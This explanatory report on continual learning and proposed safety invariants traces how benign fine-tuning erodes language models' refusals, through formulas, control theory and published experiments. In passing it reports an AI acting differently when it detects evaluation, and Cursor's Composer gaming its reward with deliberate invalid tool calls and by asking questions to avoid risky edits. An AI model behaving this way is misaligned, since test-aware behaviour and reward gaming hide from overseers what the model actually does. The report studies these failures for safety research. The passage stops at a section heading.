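# Keeping a learning system's responses to dangerous inputs fixed while its weights change

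## Models that keep learning after release

Continual learning means repeatedly changing an AI model's weights as new data arrive. The weights are the adjustable numbers that determine how a neural network, the kind of program behind systems such as ChatGPT, responds to an input. Most such systems stop learning once released. A system that kept learning from its users could stay current and learn from corrections, but it could also lose safe behaviour that its developer had trained and tested, because new learning changes the same weights. One proposed remedy is a safety invariant, a requirement that the system's responses to a designated set of dangerous inputs stay the same whatever else it learns.

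### How a refusal gets into the weights

A neural network is a long calculation. Text goes in as numbers, the network combines those numbers with its weights, and out comes a probability for every possible next word. A large language model, the text-producing kind of network, has billions of weights. They start out random, so the first outputs are nonsense, and training improves them in small moves. The developer runs the network on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a single number that grows as the outputs get further from the wanted ones. Calculus then supplies a slope for each weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. A gradient step moves every weight a short way against its slope:

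new weight = old weight − η × slope

Here η (eta), the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. A weight of 0.50 with a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01 moves to 0.48. The developer repeats this update many times, each time with the next batch.

Pretraining, the first and longest phase, trains the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. A freshly pretrained model does not reliably refuse any kind of request; it treats a request for malware as text to continue, like any other. The next phase is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a narrower set of examples. Refusal training is fine-tuning aimed at harmful requests. The developer may train the model on such requests paired with written refusals. Alternatively, people rate the model's responses, and further training makes the kind they prefer more probable, a method known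 as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

After enough of these steps, the model refuses a request for malware. A company may also put separate filters around its model, but the model itself contains no list of forbidden requests. Its tendency to refuse is spread over the same weights that hold its grammar and its knowledge of programming. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, observes in its essay *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) that no "firewall" separates safety weights from capability weights.

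A gradient step lowers the loss on the current batch. Earlier examples are not part of that loss, so the calculation doesn't account for damage to the model's responses to them. When an old response and a new one depend on the same weight, the step adjusts the weight to suit the new one. If the model loses earlier abilities or behaviour as a result, this is called catastrophic forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen described it in small networks in 1989. Larger models still have the problem, and *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 news article in Transformer, mentions some evidence that larger language models may forget worse.

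### Frozen weights and written memory

Developers mostly avoid the problem by training a model, freezing its weights, and then evaluating and releasing the frozen model. They may use feedback from users in a later version, which goes through the same stages. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) call this practice "train-then-fix" and describe its use in the best-known successes of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. AlphaGo, for example, did not learn during the 2016 match in which it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol.

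Freezing a model's weights makes safety testing meaningful because the public gets the same model that evaluators tested, and their findings hold until the next version.

ChatGPT remembers details about its users, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, takes notes on their preferences, as Hornstein describes in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*. The software stores these notes as text outside the network and puts the relevant ones into the model's input, much as it would an uploaded file. The weights don't change, though users can easily get the impression that the models are learning from them. Stored notes can alter what a model does, sometimes for the worse, but a person can read them and delete a bad one, and the underlying model is still the one that the evaluators tested. A bad lesson in the weights has no separate entry to delete, and nobody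 has a reliable way to remove it and leave the rest. The developer can go back to an earlier copy of all the weights, but would also lose every good lesson since.

### A coding assistant that learns from its users

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's essay describes an imaginary programming assistant, CodeBot, whose weights are frozen in January. CodeBot does not know about a software library released in March. It cannot learn a team's conventions, and it repeats the same mistake in the same codebase even after a hundred corrections. Text memory helps with some of this, but the model has to reprocess its notes in every session, which costs money. These limits make a second kind of CodeBot appealing, one whose weights change whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion.

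Evaluators test this CodeBot before release, and it passes. It refuses to write malware and explains why, gives limited help with known vulnerabilities and attaches warnings, and writes code that follows standard security guidelines. CodeBot then keeps learning for six months, and the essay describes several ways the test results could stop being true. CodeBot could get better at exploiting vulnerabilities from discussing them with security researchers who have legitimate reasons to ask. It could also start to behave differently when a conversation looks like a formal test, so that it is more cautious with evaluators than with customers.

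The case most relevant to this report is the slow erosion of refusals. Some users push back when CodeBot refuses, and most of them are professionals with a good reason or developers in a hurry. If updates are based on user satisfaction, CodeBot gradually refuses less over thousands of conversations, even if no one attacks it.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how a real code-completion model learns from its users. It gives a simplified reward of 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so training favours showing a suggestion whenever p is above 25%. This is sensible for code completion, but suppose CodeBot learned under the same rule and a refusal counted as showing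 nothing. Someone who asks for exploit code will probably accept it if it works. If p is 0.9, the average reward is 0.65 for complying and 0 for refusing, so the updates push CodeBot toward complying, whether the user is a penetration tester or a thief.

CodeBot is a thought experiment, and a developer could choose a better reward. The measurements come from experiments in which researchers fine-tuned real models on harmless data and counted the refusals that disappeared. But the example does show that an evaluation of the released weights is valid only for a limited time once those weights start to change, even if nobody intends harm.

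The essay warns that if evaluators keep testing a model that is still learning, the model could learn from the tests and get better at passing them without getting safer. The computer scientist Yejin Choi raised a related concern at Davos in January 2026, when she recalled that students of machine learning are taught to regard mixing training with testing as "almost a sin". A developer can partly address this by keeping test conversations out of the data the model learns from. The expense of testing is harder to avoid, since a thorough evaluation for, say, help with biological weapons takes experts and time, and the weights may have changed again before they finish.

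Some alignment techniques and regulations also assume that a model stays fixed. *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a keynote at a 2025 research conference, pointed out that many alignment techniques assume a single static base model. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, the law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2025) makes a similar point about regulation. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both have provisions that identify models by the computing power used to train them, and an audit before sale measures what a model can do at the time. If each user's copy kept learning separately, there would be at least as many models as users.

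### How much deployed systems learn, as of December 2026

As of early December 2026, the general-purpose language models that most people use do not change their weights in response to conversations. Wilf-Townsend wrote in December 2025 that no AI laboratory had released a general model that updates itself through everyday use. In the summer of 2026, *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, from the industry newsletter Gradient Flow, counted more than 20 startups built around some form of continual learning. The forms already arriving were mostly stored memories and revised instructions, and routine weight updates remained harder. The most recent dated statement, Google Research's *The sleep framework* of 27 October 2026, describes deployed models as "largely static" and proposes a "sleep" phase in which a language model absorbs new facts. Sholto Douglas, a researcher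 at Anthropic, had predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. If anyone has solved it, the solution had not reached ordinary products by late October.

There are commercially important exceptions. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft deployed a system that matches drivers to riders and updates itself from the outcomes. Behdin and colleagues report that it brought in more than $30 million a year in additional revenue. Among language models, the main exceptions come from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Its Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit, was handling over 400 million requests a day in 2025. Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting version made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted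 its suggestions at a 28% higher rate.

In 2026 Cursor extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, turns the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the new version and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse.

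Composer's weights stay fixed between releases, so it still goes through the usual cycle of training, freezing, evaluation and release, but several times a day rather than every few months like other models. Each five-hour cycle also has to include data collection and training, which leaves enough time for an automated benchmark but not for weeks of probing by outside experts.

Composer also provides some evidence of drift. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which the model had issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so Composer was never penalized for these commands and learned to issue them deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues say the rate of editing would have dropped precipitously if Cursor had not intervened.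 The engineers noticed both habits and corrected the reward. Neither habit was dangerous, but both were unintended, and they appeared in a narrow, closely watched product where a fall in editing is easy to see on a chart. If a model began to comply slightly more often with rare, harmful requests, the change would be much harder to detect in the same data.

Cursor also still makes conventional releases. Its *Introducing Grok 4.6*, from August 2026, announces a model made with SpaceXAI as a named version, extensively tested before release, and does not mention live weight updates.

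### Stability and plasticity

Developers of a system that learns in use have to balance stability, the retention of what the model already does, against plasticity, its ability to learn new things. Both depend on the same weights. A frozen model is perfectly stable but has no plasticity. Large gradient steps on new data make a model learn and forget quickly, and smaller steps slow down both. Plasticity can also decline by itself. Dohare and colleagues reported in 2024 that networks may become worse at learning after very long training.

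Good methods can improve the trade-off between learning new things and retaining old ones. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied five years of Bosch maintenance records covering 25 product configurations. New configurations kept entering production while the old ones stayed in operation, and the machines generated too much data for the company to store it all and retrain from scratch. Methods designed to learn without forgetting cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives, which included plain fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. The evidence for language models is less settled. Google's Nested Learning, a design from 2025, gives a network some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that such designs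 were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less".

Forgetting slightly less is worth money in a maintenance model, but it may matter very little for refusals. Research on continual learning usually scores a method by its average performance over the old tasks, so a model that kept 99% of its earlier behaviour would score very well even if the missing 1% included the refusal to write malware.

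The proposed safety invariant addresses this problem by letting the system change everywhere except in its responses to a dangerous set, the inputs on which those responses are meant to stay fixed. CodeBot could learn the March library and the team's conventions, and even change how it judges code, while still refusing requests for malware after every update. The proposal requires both enforcement and specification. Enforcement is the engineering problem of keeping the protected responses fixed while the weights change, which is difficult because the same weights also serve everything the system is supposed to learn. Specification is the problem of deciding which inputs belong in the set, including rewordings, disguised requests and dangers that nobody had thought of at the time of release. Either can fail separately, since even flawless enforcement doesn't cover a request that the specification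 missed, and a complete specification without enforcement provides only a very good test of whether the responses have changed. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative listed "properties preserved under learning" among the pieces of theory that did not yet exist in mature form.

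## What it means to keep a response fixed

A requirement that CodeBot's responses to dangerous requests "stay the same" can mean several things. CodeBot might have to repeat its old refusal word for word, always refuse but possibly in different words, or refuse often enough. Each reading permits different updates to the weights, so a developer has to pick one before checking whether a learning method satisfies it.

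w₀ denotes the weights at release, wₜ the weights after t updates, D the dangerous set, and f(x, w) the response of a model with weights w to input x. The definitions below are ordered roughly from strict to loose.

### Identical outputs

The strictest invariant requires, for every input x in D and after every update,

f(x, wₜ) = f(x, w₀)

If CodeBot answered a request for ransomware with "I can't help with that" on the day of its release, it has to give that answer forever. Language models usually pick each word at random according to its probability, so the same weights can produce different refusals of the same request. The equation therefore has to apply to the probabilities, or to the response produced by always taking the most probable next word.

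A program can check exact equality on a stored list of inputs without any judgement about which responses are harmful. But requiring exact equality also preserves the released model's mistakes. Suppose D contains 10,000 requests and the released CodeBot wrongly complied with 40 of them. An update that corrected those 40 responses would violate the invariant, and so would one that removed a defunct security hotline from a refusal.

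### A bounded change in probabilities

A looser rule lets the probabilities move a little. For a particular dangerous input, let q(y) be the released model's probability of giving the output y, and p(y) the current model's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far p has moved from q:

KL(p‖q) = sum over all outputs y of p(y) × ln(p(y) / q(y))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the current model puts more probability on outputs that were rare at release. The invariant is that the divergence stays at or below some small limit ε on every input in D.

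Suppose CodeBot originally refused a request for ransomware 99% of the time and complied 1%. If an update raises compliance to 5%, the divergence is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.01), or about 0.041. If compliance rises to 50%, the divergence is about 1.61. The order of the two distributions matters, because swapping them in the 50% case gives only 0.64. Putting the current model first gives more weight to outputs that have become more common, which is where a lost refusal would show up.

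Even a limit as low as 0.05 allows that fivefold rise in compliance, and it also rules out some harmless changes. Suppose 90% of the original responses open with "Sorry", 9% open with "I can't", and 1% comply. An update that swaps the shares of the two refusals leaves compliance at 1%, but the divergence is 1.87, higher than for the update that made CodeBot comply half the time. This is possible because KL divergence measures how much the output has changed, regardless of which outputs are harmful.

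If the developer compares each update with the previous version instead of the released one, five updates can each stay within the limit of 0.05 while compliance rises from 1% to 5%, 13%, 24%, 37% and then 51%.

### Forbidden and allowed responses

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, define safety by what a model must not do. Let O be a set of pairs (x, y), each made up of an input and an undesirable output. A model is O-aligned if

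f(x, w) ≠ y for every pair (x, y) in O

Their example pairs the question "How to make a bomb?" with any response that gives usable instructions. The set can be infinite, can differ between applications or users, and can change over time. Under this rule, CodeBot may reword its refusals, drop the dead hotline or point people to defensive material instead. It may also reply with gibberish, since the definition deliberately doesn't require responses to be useful.

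A model that keeps learning must also keep this property when its weights are updated. Bakman and colleagues' stronger definition requires the model to remain O-aligned after one gradient step of any size on a given dataset. The step size can be zero, so the model must already be O-aligned before the update. Requiring this for only one step is a minimal demand, because a model that fails it is unlikely to remain O-aligned through longer training. They also prove that no amount of testing the current model's responses can establish this stronger property.

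Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, state a similar rule for programs that act step by step. One of their examples is Frozen Lake, a small grid game in which the player crosses ice to reach a goal and has to avoid holes. They label an action unsafe if it has any chance of putting the player in a hole on the next step, and they call a state safety-critical if at least one available action there is unsafe. A policy, meaning the program's rule for choosing actions, is safe if

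the most probable action in s is an allowed action, for every safety-critical state s

A player with a hole on the right may go up, down or left, and an update may change which of these it prefers. The definition covers only the next move, so Anisimov and colleagues also have to assume that every safety-critical state has at least one safe action. Otherwise a safe move could lead to a square from which every move ends in a hole.

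With four possible moves, allowing three is the same as forbidding one. With text, the two approaches differ because a list of forbidden responses permits any response that nobody has classified, while a list of allowed responses blocks it. Allowing only refusals is therefore safer against new kinds of harm, but it makes mistakes in the dangerous set more serious. If D includes a harmless question about how antivirus software recognises ransomware, CodeBot has to refuse it. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal, and here the invariant would make it permanent.

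Both rules treat the model as giving one output per input. Anisimov and colleagues assume that their program always takes its most probable action, because a program that chooses at random can take an unsafe action even when the most probable one is safe. Chatbots usually choose their responses at random. If CodeBot complies with a request for malware once in a thousand attempts, a million attempts will yield about a thousand pieces of malware, even though its most probable response is a refusal. For such a model, the invariant must limit the total probability of forbidden responses to each input.

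### An average failure rate

The loosest definition here limits only the average. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, use a function φ that scores failure on one input; it could be 0 for a safe response and 1 for a harmful one. An update mechanism takes the current weights and a new dataset and produces a change to the weights. They call the mechanism δ-safe if, whatever the new dataset contains,

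the average of φ over the protected inputs, after the update, ≤ δ

The definition is strict about the new data, which could come from an attacker, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues meet it by certifying a region of weights in advance. The definition is much less strict about individual responses. If δ is 1% and there are 10,000 equally weighted requests, 100 may fail, and they need not be the same 100 after each update. If one of the 10,000 is a request for help with a biological weapon, the model could answer it in full and still meet the definition, because that would be only one of the 100 permitted failures.

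Anisimov and colleagues trained a program to play the game Frozen Lake with one arrangement of holes, let it learn a second arrangement without any protection, and then tested it on the first again. Averaged over ten training runs, it still chose a safe action in 88% of the safety-critical states, but only 10% of its walks were safe, because one bad move on the usual route is enough to make a walk unsafe. In their other game, where the player collects apples and has to avoid poisoned ones, unprotected learning left a similar share of the critical states safe (93%), but every walk was safe because the player never reached the states where it would have chosen badly. Frozen Lake is probably the better guide to dangerous requests, because attackers look for the inputs on which a model fails.

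A developer can make the requirement on the average stricter. If φ is either 0 or 1, setting δ to zero rules out every failure on inputs that have any chance of occurring. A less drastic option is to set a separate limit for each kind of danger, so that good behaviour on thousands of ordinary malware requests cannot offset a failure on biological weapons.

The table below applies the five rules to an imaginary CodeBot that, at release, refused each of 1,000 dangerous requests with 99% probability. The rules limit KL divergence from release to 0.05 and average failure to 1%. The three rules on the right depend only on the most probable response.

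| What the update does | Identical outputs | Bounded KL | No forbidden output | Allowed responses only | Average failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every refusal completely new wording | Violated | Violated | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Raises compliance from 1% to 5% on every request | Violated | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Turns one refusal into working malware | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Satisfied |

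Only the requirement of identical outputs rules out the rise to 5%, which is the kind of slow erosion that CodeBot's impatient users could cause. Replacing the requirement about the most probable response with a 1% limit on the probability of harm would also rule out the rise, and would still let the developer change the wording.

### Leaving room to learn

An update that changes nothing satisfies all of these rules, provided the released model did. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that under their own definition, the do-nothing mechanism is δ-safe, and a region containing only the old weights is a valid but useless safe region. They therefore look for the largest region they can certify. The definition cannot require good performance on the new task, because nobody knows the new data in advance and an attacker may have chosen it.

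*Generalized Residual Closure* (2026) gives a simple way to see how the choice of invariant affects plasticity. It protects a declared list of old responsibilities instead of every old response. In its simplest model, an edit d to the system changes the record of those responsibilities by A × d, where A is a fixed matrix, so an edit leaves them all intact exactly when A × d = 0. Each recorded quantity adds one equation the edit must satisfy. A system with a million adjustable numbers and a thousand such equations can still change in at least 999,000 independent directions. Recording the probability of every word in every old refusal would add far more equations than recording whether the system refuses, and could leave no room for change. Real networks are not linear, so the paper also requires a check of the actual responsibilities before the system accepts an edit.

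Researchers have to measure how much room the safe limits leave for learning, because Anisimov and colleagues' guarantee does not ensure that those limits include a policy that can reach the goal. In the standard four-by-four Frozen Lake, they did include one. The protected program stayed safe in every critical state of the old arrangement, and both it and the unprotected program completed the new arrangement every time. On an eight-by-eight board, protection modestly reduced performance on the new task. These are tiny environments with four actions, so the results are little guide to how much room a language model would have.

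### The opening of a refusal and the rest of it

The definitions so far leave "response" undefined. A language model produces its response one token at a time, and the early tokens are the easiest to check. A test might check whether the response starts with "I'm sorry", or compare the current and released models' probabilities for only the first token.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, found that this can go badly wrong. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a programming model, on 300 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Then they gave it 110 other harmful requests and grouped these by the model's initial probability of refusing. They counted the responses that opened as refusals and went on to provide harmful content:

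| Initial probability of refusal | Requests | Refusal followed by harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 32 | 22 |

That makes 83 of 110, and the share was more than two thirds even in the group most likely to refuse. The counts come from a single model that the researchers had deliberately trained on harmful answers, so they do not show how often ordinary learning would have the same effect. They are enough to show that a developer cannot judge the whole response by its opening.

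The opening of a response still matters. In another test, on 30 requests, Tian and colleagues altered the model's internal state to make it less likely to begin with a refusal, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 10% to 63%.

Measuring KL divergence only at the first token can miss failures later in a refusal. The divergence between two models' distributions over complete responses equals the divergence at the first token plus the sum of the expected divergences at later tokens, with the expectation taken over the current model's own responses. Limiting the first-token divergence does not limit the later terms. Small failure rates also accumulate, so a model with a 99% chance of continuing its refusal at each of 40 tokens completes the refusal only 67% of the time.

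Tian and colleagues' own defence trains the model to keep its first-token probabilities close to those of the original model, and rewards every token of a complete two-sentence refusal. Combining the two worked better than either alone in all 15 pairings of model and benchmark they tried.

A complete refusal isn't always the right thing to protect, though. CodeBot was supposed to give limited help with known vulnerabilities and attach warnings. The limit on detail and the warning have to stay, but the wording can improve. A forbidden set defined over whole responses can express this, but then a person or program has to judge each response in full. Tian and colleagues used another language model as the judge. When a response began with a refusal, they had the judge score what came after it.

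Preserving a model's internal recognition that a request is harmful may not be enough to keep it from complying either. Tian and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal states of three models before and after harmful fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the classifiers could still tell harmful requests from benign ones almost perfectly, scoring above 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the same models complied with about 97% to 98% of the harmful requests in one benchmark. This shows that a model can retain the information that a request is harmful and still comply. It doesn't show that the original safety mechanism survived intact, because the researchers trained new classifiers for each version of a model.

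### Invariant sets in control theory

Engineers who design controllers for cars and robots have worked with invariants for longer. A set of states is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the mathematics to Nagumo in the 1940s and the general idea of safety to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who in 1977 separated safety (bad things do not happen) from liveness (good things eventually do). By this definition a parked car is safe, and a model that never updates is safe in much the same way.

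Adaptive cruise control is a standard example. Let h be the distance to the car ahead minus 1.8 times the speed, and call the state safe when h is zero or more. At 30 metres per second the gap then has to be at least 54 metres. Nagumo's condition, for a smooth h whose slope is not zero at the boundary, is that the safe set is forward invariant exactly when h is never falling at a point where h = 0. A control barrier function extends the condition to the interior of the set. It is an h for which the controller can always find a command that satisfies

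rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If α(h) = h, a car with 20 metres to spare may lose them at up to 20 metres per second, a car with 2 metres to spare at up to 2 metres per second, and a car with nothing to spare may not lose any. A safety filter built on this rule changes the driver's or the cruise control's command only as much as it has to.

The same definition fits a learning model if its weights are the state. Let S be the set of all weights at which the protected responses hold. The safety invariant requires that if the initial weights w₀ are in S, all later weights wₜ are too. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) distinguishes controlled invariance, where some controller could keep the system in the set, from forward invariance, where a particular controller does keep it there. For weights, controlled invariance is trivial, since a developer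 can always stop updating them. The hard part is finding a method that keeps the weights in S while the model learns.

Control theory also has controllers that learn as they operate. Taylor and Ames (2019), in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, designed a cruise control that estimates the friction acting on the car and revises its estimates while driving, so the same speed and gap can produce a different command a minute later. The estimates never have to become correct for the controller to keep the car at a safe distance. It did so in a simulation that started with estimates ten times the true values.

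Learning makes the guarantee harder to get. Taylor and Ames give a simple example in which a controller meets a relaxed condition modelled on the ordinary barrier rule, but the system settles into a cycle that repeatedly carries it out of the safe set. As Mirtaba and Cohen (2026), in *High Order Tuners for Adaptive Safety of Robotic Systems*, explain, the physical safe set is not itself forward invariant under such methods. The forward-invariant set covers physical states and estimates together. With a single unknown quantity, the condition is

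h − (estimation error)² / (2γ) ≥ 0

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. With an error of 2 and γ at 0.5, the system has to start with h at 4 or more; with γ at 2, a starting value of 1 is enough. Faster adaptation has its own costs, because it can amplify sensor noise and cause oscillations.

*BarrierSteer* (2026) applies barrier functions to a language model's hidden states, the numbers that the model computes between its input and its output. The method adjusts these numbers to keep them in, or move them toward, a region that it has learned to treat as safe. The guarantee is local and covers the learned constraints, so its value depends on how well those constraints capture what is safe.

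Adaptive cruise control protects a physical state, the gap to the car ahead, and its rule for turning measurements into commands can change as much as that requires. The proposed invariant for CodeBot protects part of the input-output rule itself. Neither protection implies the other. A car with a fixed braking rule can still hit the car ahead when the road freezes, and CodeBot could go on giving the same answer to a question about a software library after someone discovers that the recommended code lets intruders in. Engineers can protect the gap because the car's sensors measure it many times a second. A chatbot has no comparable measurement of how close a reply came to causing harm, so its developer protects the replies instead, and has to revisit that choice when the same reply starts to have different consequences.

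## How learning on harmless data changes responses to dangerous requests

CodeBot uses the same weights to respond to different requests, so fine-tuning it on a new software library can also change how it answers requests for malware. A short formula gives the size and direction of the change for a single small gradient step.

### The interference formula

Let f(x, w) be a single number that the model, with weights w, computes from an input x, such as a score for its tendency to refuse. The gradient g(x) lists the slope of f with respect to each weight.

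Suppose the model takes a step to learn from a harmless input h. The loss on h depends on the weights only through the output f(h, w). If s is the rate at which the loss rises as that output rises, then the loss slope for each weight is s times the matching entry of g(h), and the gradient step changes the weights by

change in w = −η × s × g(h)

The output on a dangerous input d has its own gradient, g(d). When the weights change slightly, this output changes by the inner product of g(d) and the change in w, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. So

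change in f(d, w) ≈ −η × s × [g(d) · g(h)]

This is a first-order approximation, and its error shrinks with the square of the step size η, which the developer chooses. The formula is the same whether or not d is dangerous. The slope s reflects how far the model was from the wanted answer on h, and the inner product measures how much the outputs on h and d depend on the same weights in the same direction. If the inner product is zero, learning h does not change the response to d. If it is positive, a step that raises or lowers the refusal score on h moves the score on d the same way, so training on harmless data can strengthen refusals as well as weaken them.

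### A two-weight example

Suppose CodeBot used only two weights to decide whether to refuse a request. x₁ is 1 if the request involves malware, and x₂ is 1 if its purpose is defensive. The model refuses when the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above 0. At release, w₁ is 2 and w₂ is 1.

The dangerous input d = (1, 0) is a plain request for malware. It scores 2, so CodeBot refuses it. The harmless input h = (1, 1) is a question about how antivirus software recognises malware. It scores 3, so CodeBot refuses that too, which is an over-refusal. A user corrects the mistake, and the correction becomes a training example with a target score of −1.

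The loss is half the squared error, so s is the score minus the target, which is 4. The gradient of a linear score is the input, so g(h) = (1, 1). With a step size of 0.5, the weights change by −0.5 × 4 × (1, 1) = (−2, −2), and the new weights are (0, −1).

| Input | Score before | Score after one step |
|---|---|---|
| h = (1, 1), antivirus question | 3, refuses | −1, answers |
| d = (1, 0), malware request | 2, refuses | 0, complies |

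CodeBot has learned exactly what the user wanted, but it has also stopped refusing to write malware. The formula predicts this, since g(d) · g(h) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1 and the score on d therefore changes by −0.5 × 4 × 1 = −2. The prediction is exact here because the score is linear. A dangerous request with the input (1, −1), where −1 marks an openly hostile purpose, has an inner product of zero with h, so its score stays at 1 after the step.

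Weights of (2, −3) would have met both goals, giving −1 on the antivirus question and still giving 2 on the malware request. Gradient descent did not reach (2, −3) because the loss on h has the same slope for both weights, so the step splits the correction evenly between them. That step is the shortest move that corrects h, with a length of about 2.8, compared with 4 for the move to (2, −3).

Smaller steps don't solve the problem. With a step size of 0.1, the score on d falls by a fifth with each step, from 2 to 1.6 to 1.28, and after ten steps it is 0.21. CodeBot still refuses, so a test that records only whether it refuses or complies would show no change, even though nearly all of the margin is gone. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies the same situation in language models, examining when training them to answer harmless requests they had refused also makes them comply with harmful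 ones.

### Many weights and many steps

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analysed how learning one example changes a language model's predictions on others. A language model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, so the slope s becomes a list, and the inner product becomes a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. Another factor converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the table for one pair of inputs has ten billion entries. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses this formula to study over-refusal. Because the table is so large, the paper applies the formula only to the first token of the response and approximates the table.

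The formula predicts the effect of one training step, but a fine-tuning run takes hundreds. A developer could add up the predictions if the inner products stayed the same throughout. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that in some runs the table of inner products changes in magnitude but keeps nearly the same pattern, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the table at the start (1 would be an identical pattern). This is encouraging for predictions about average behaviour, but less so for predictions about refusals. A similarity of 0.99 still allows a change of about 14% of the table's overall magnitude, and the entries that link harmless inputs to dangerous ones may be small enough for such a change to outweigh them.

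Training on harmless data can change a model's refusals even if the first gradient step completely avoids the directions in weight space that refusals depend on. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that these sensitive directions can move as the weights change, and that the curvature of the new task's loss can turn later steps toward them. The paper contrasts gradient steps with random ones, which would hardly affect refusals in a large model. If refusals depended on 1,000 directions among a billion weights, a step in a random direction would have only about a millionth of its squared length in those directions.

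Springer and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, movement into sensitive directions grows at least with the square of training time. The damage grows with the square of that movement, and so with the fourth power of time, at least early in training. Doubling the length of such a run would multiply the damage by 16, which would look like a sudden collapse after little early damage. They confirmed on real models that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, but computing the curvature term required too much computation. They have therefore shown that curvature could cause the observed losses, but not how much of them it causes.

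### What harmless fine-tuning does to refusals

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that harmless fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals. Springer and colleagues describe early experiments in which Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo began to lose refusals within five gradient steps on ordinary instruction data, and 100 harmless examples could be enough. In 2025, Xie and colleagues reduced the number to ten by deliberately overfitting the model to those examples.

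Those models are now old, but the problem persists in newer ones. In the broadest recent test, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Most runs lasted 200 steps on 1,600 examples and used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then gave each model 288 harmful requests and counted how often it complied. Compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points, their threshold for weakened refusal, in 84 of the 138 runs. The table shows some of the results, with the number of runs in brackets.

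| Model | Compliance before | Runs that weakened refusal | Other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% (9) | 0.3–1.4% (6) |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% (9) | 21.9–28.1% (6) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 18.1–23.6% (4) | 1.7–15.3% (11) |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% (9) | 0.3–1.0% (6) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights trained | 0.7% | 53.5–84.4% (9) | none |

How much refusal weakened depended heavily on the training data. Training on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers, weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models, and training on the similar Dolly collection did so in 18 of 21. Code-Alpaca, the dataset most like what CodeBot would learn from, weakened it in 15 of 21, with a median rise of 15 points. Training on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) or medical exam questions (MedQA) mostly left refusals unchanged. When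 asked for instructions on robbing a bank, Llama-3.1-8B gave a numbered plan after training on Alpaca but still refused after the same amount of training on mathematics.

The interference formula offers a possible explanation, which Cao and colleagues did not test. Instruction data train a model to answer "how do I" requests directly, as it would when complying with a harmful request, so the gradients probably overlap more than they do for arithmetic. But the type of data does not reliably predict the effect. In one model, OLMo-2-13B, the mathematics problems raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points.

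Chance also affects harmful compliance. Runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training, ended up a median of 5 points apart, and 26 points apart in one case. For a system like CodeBot that updates itself repeatedly, a harmless result from one update is therefore weak evidence about the next, even if the data look the same.

### What the model loses

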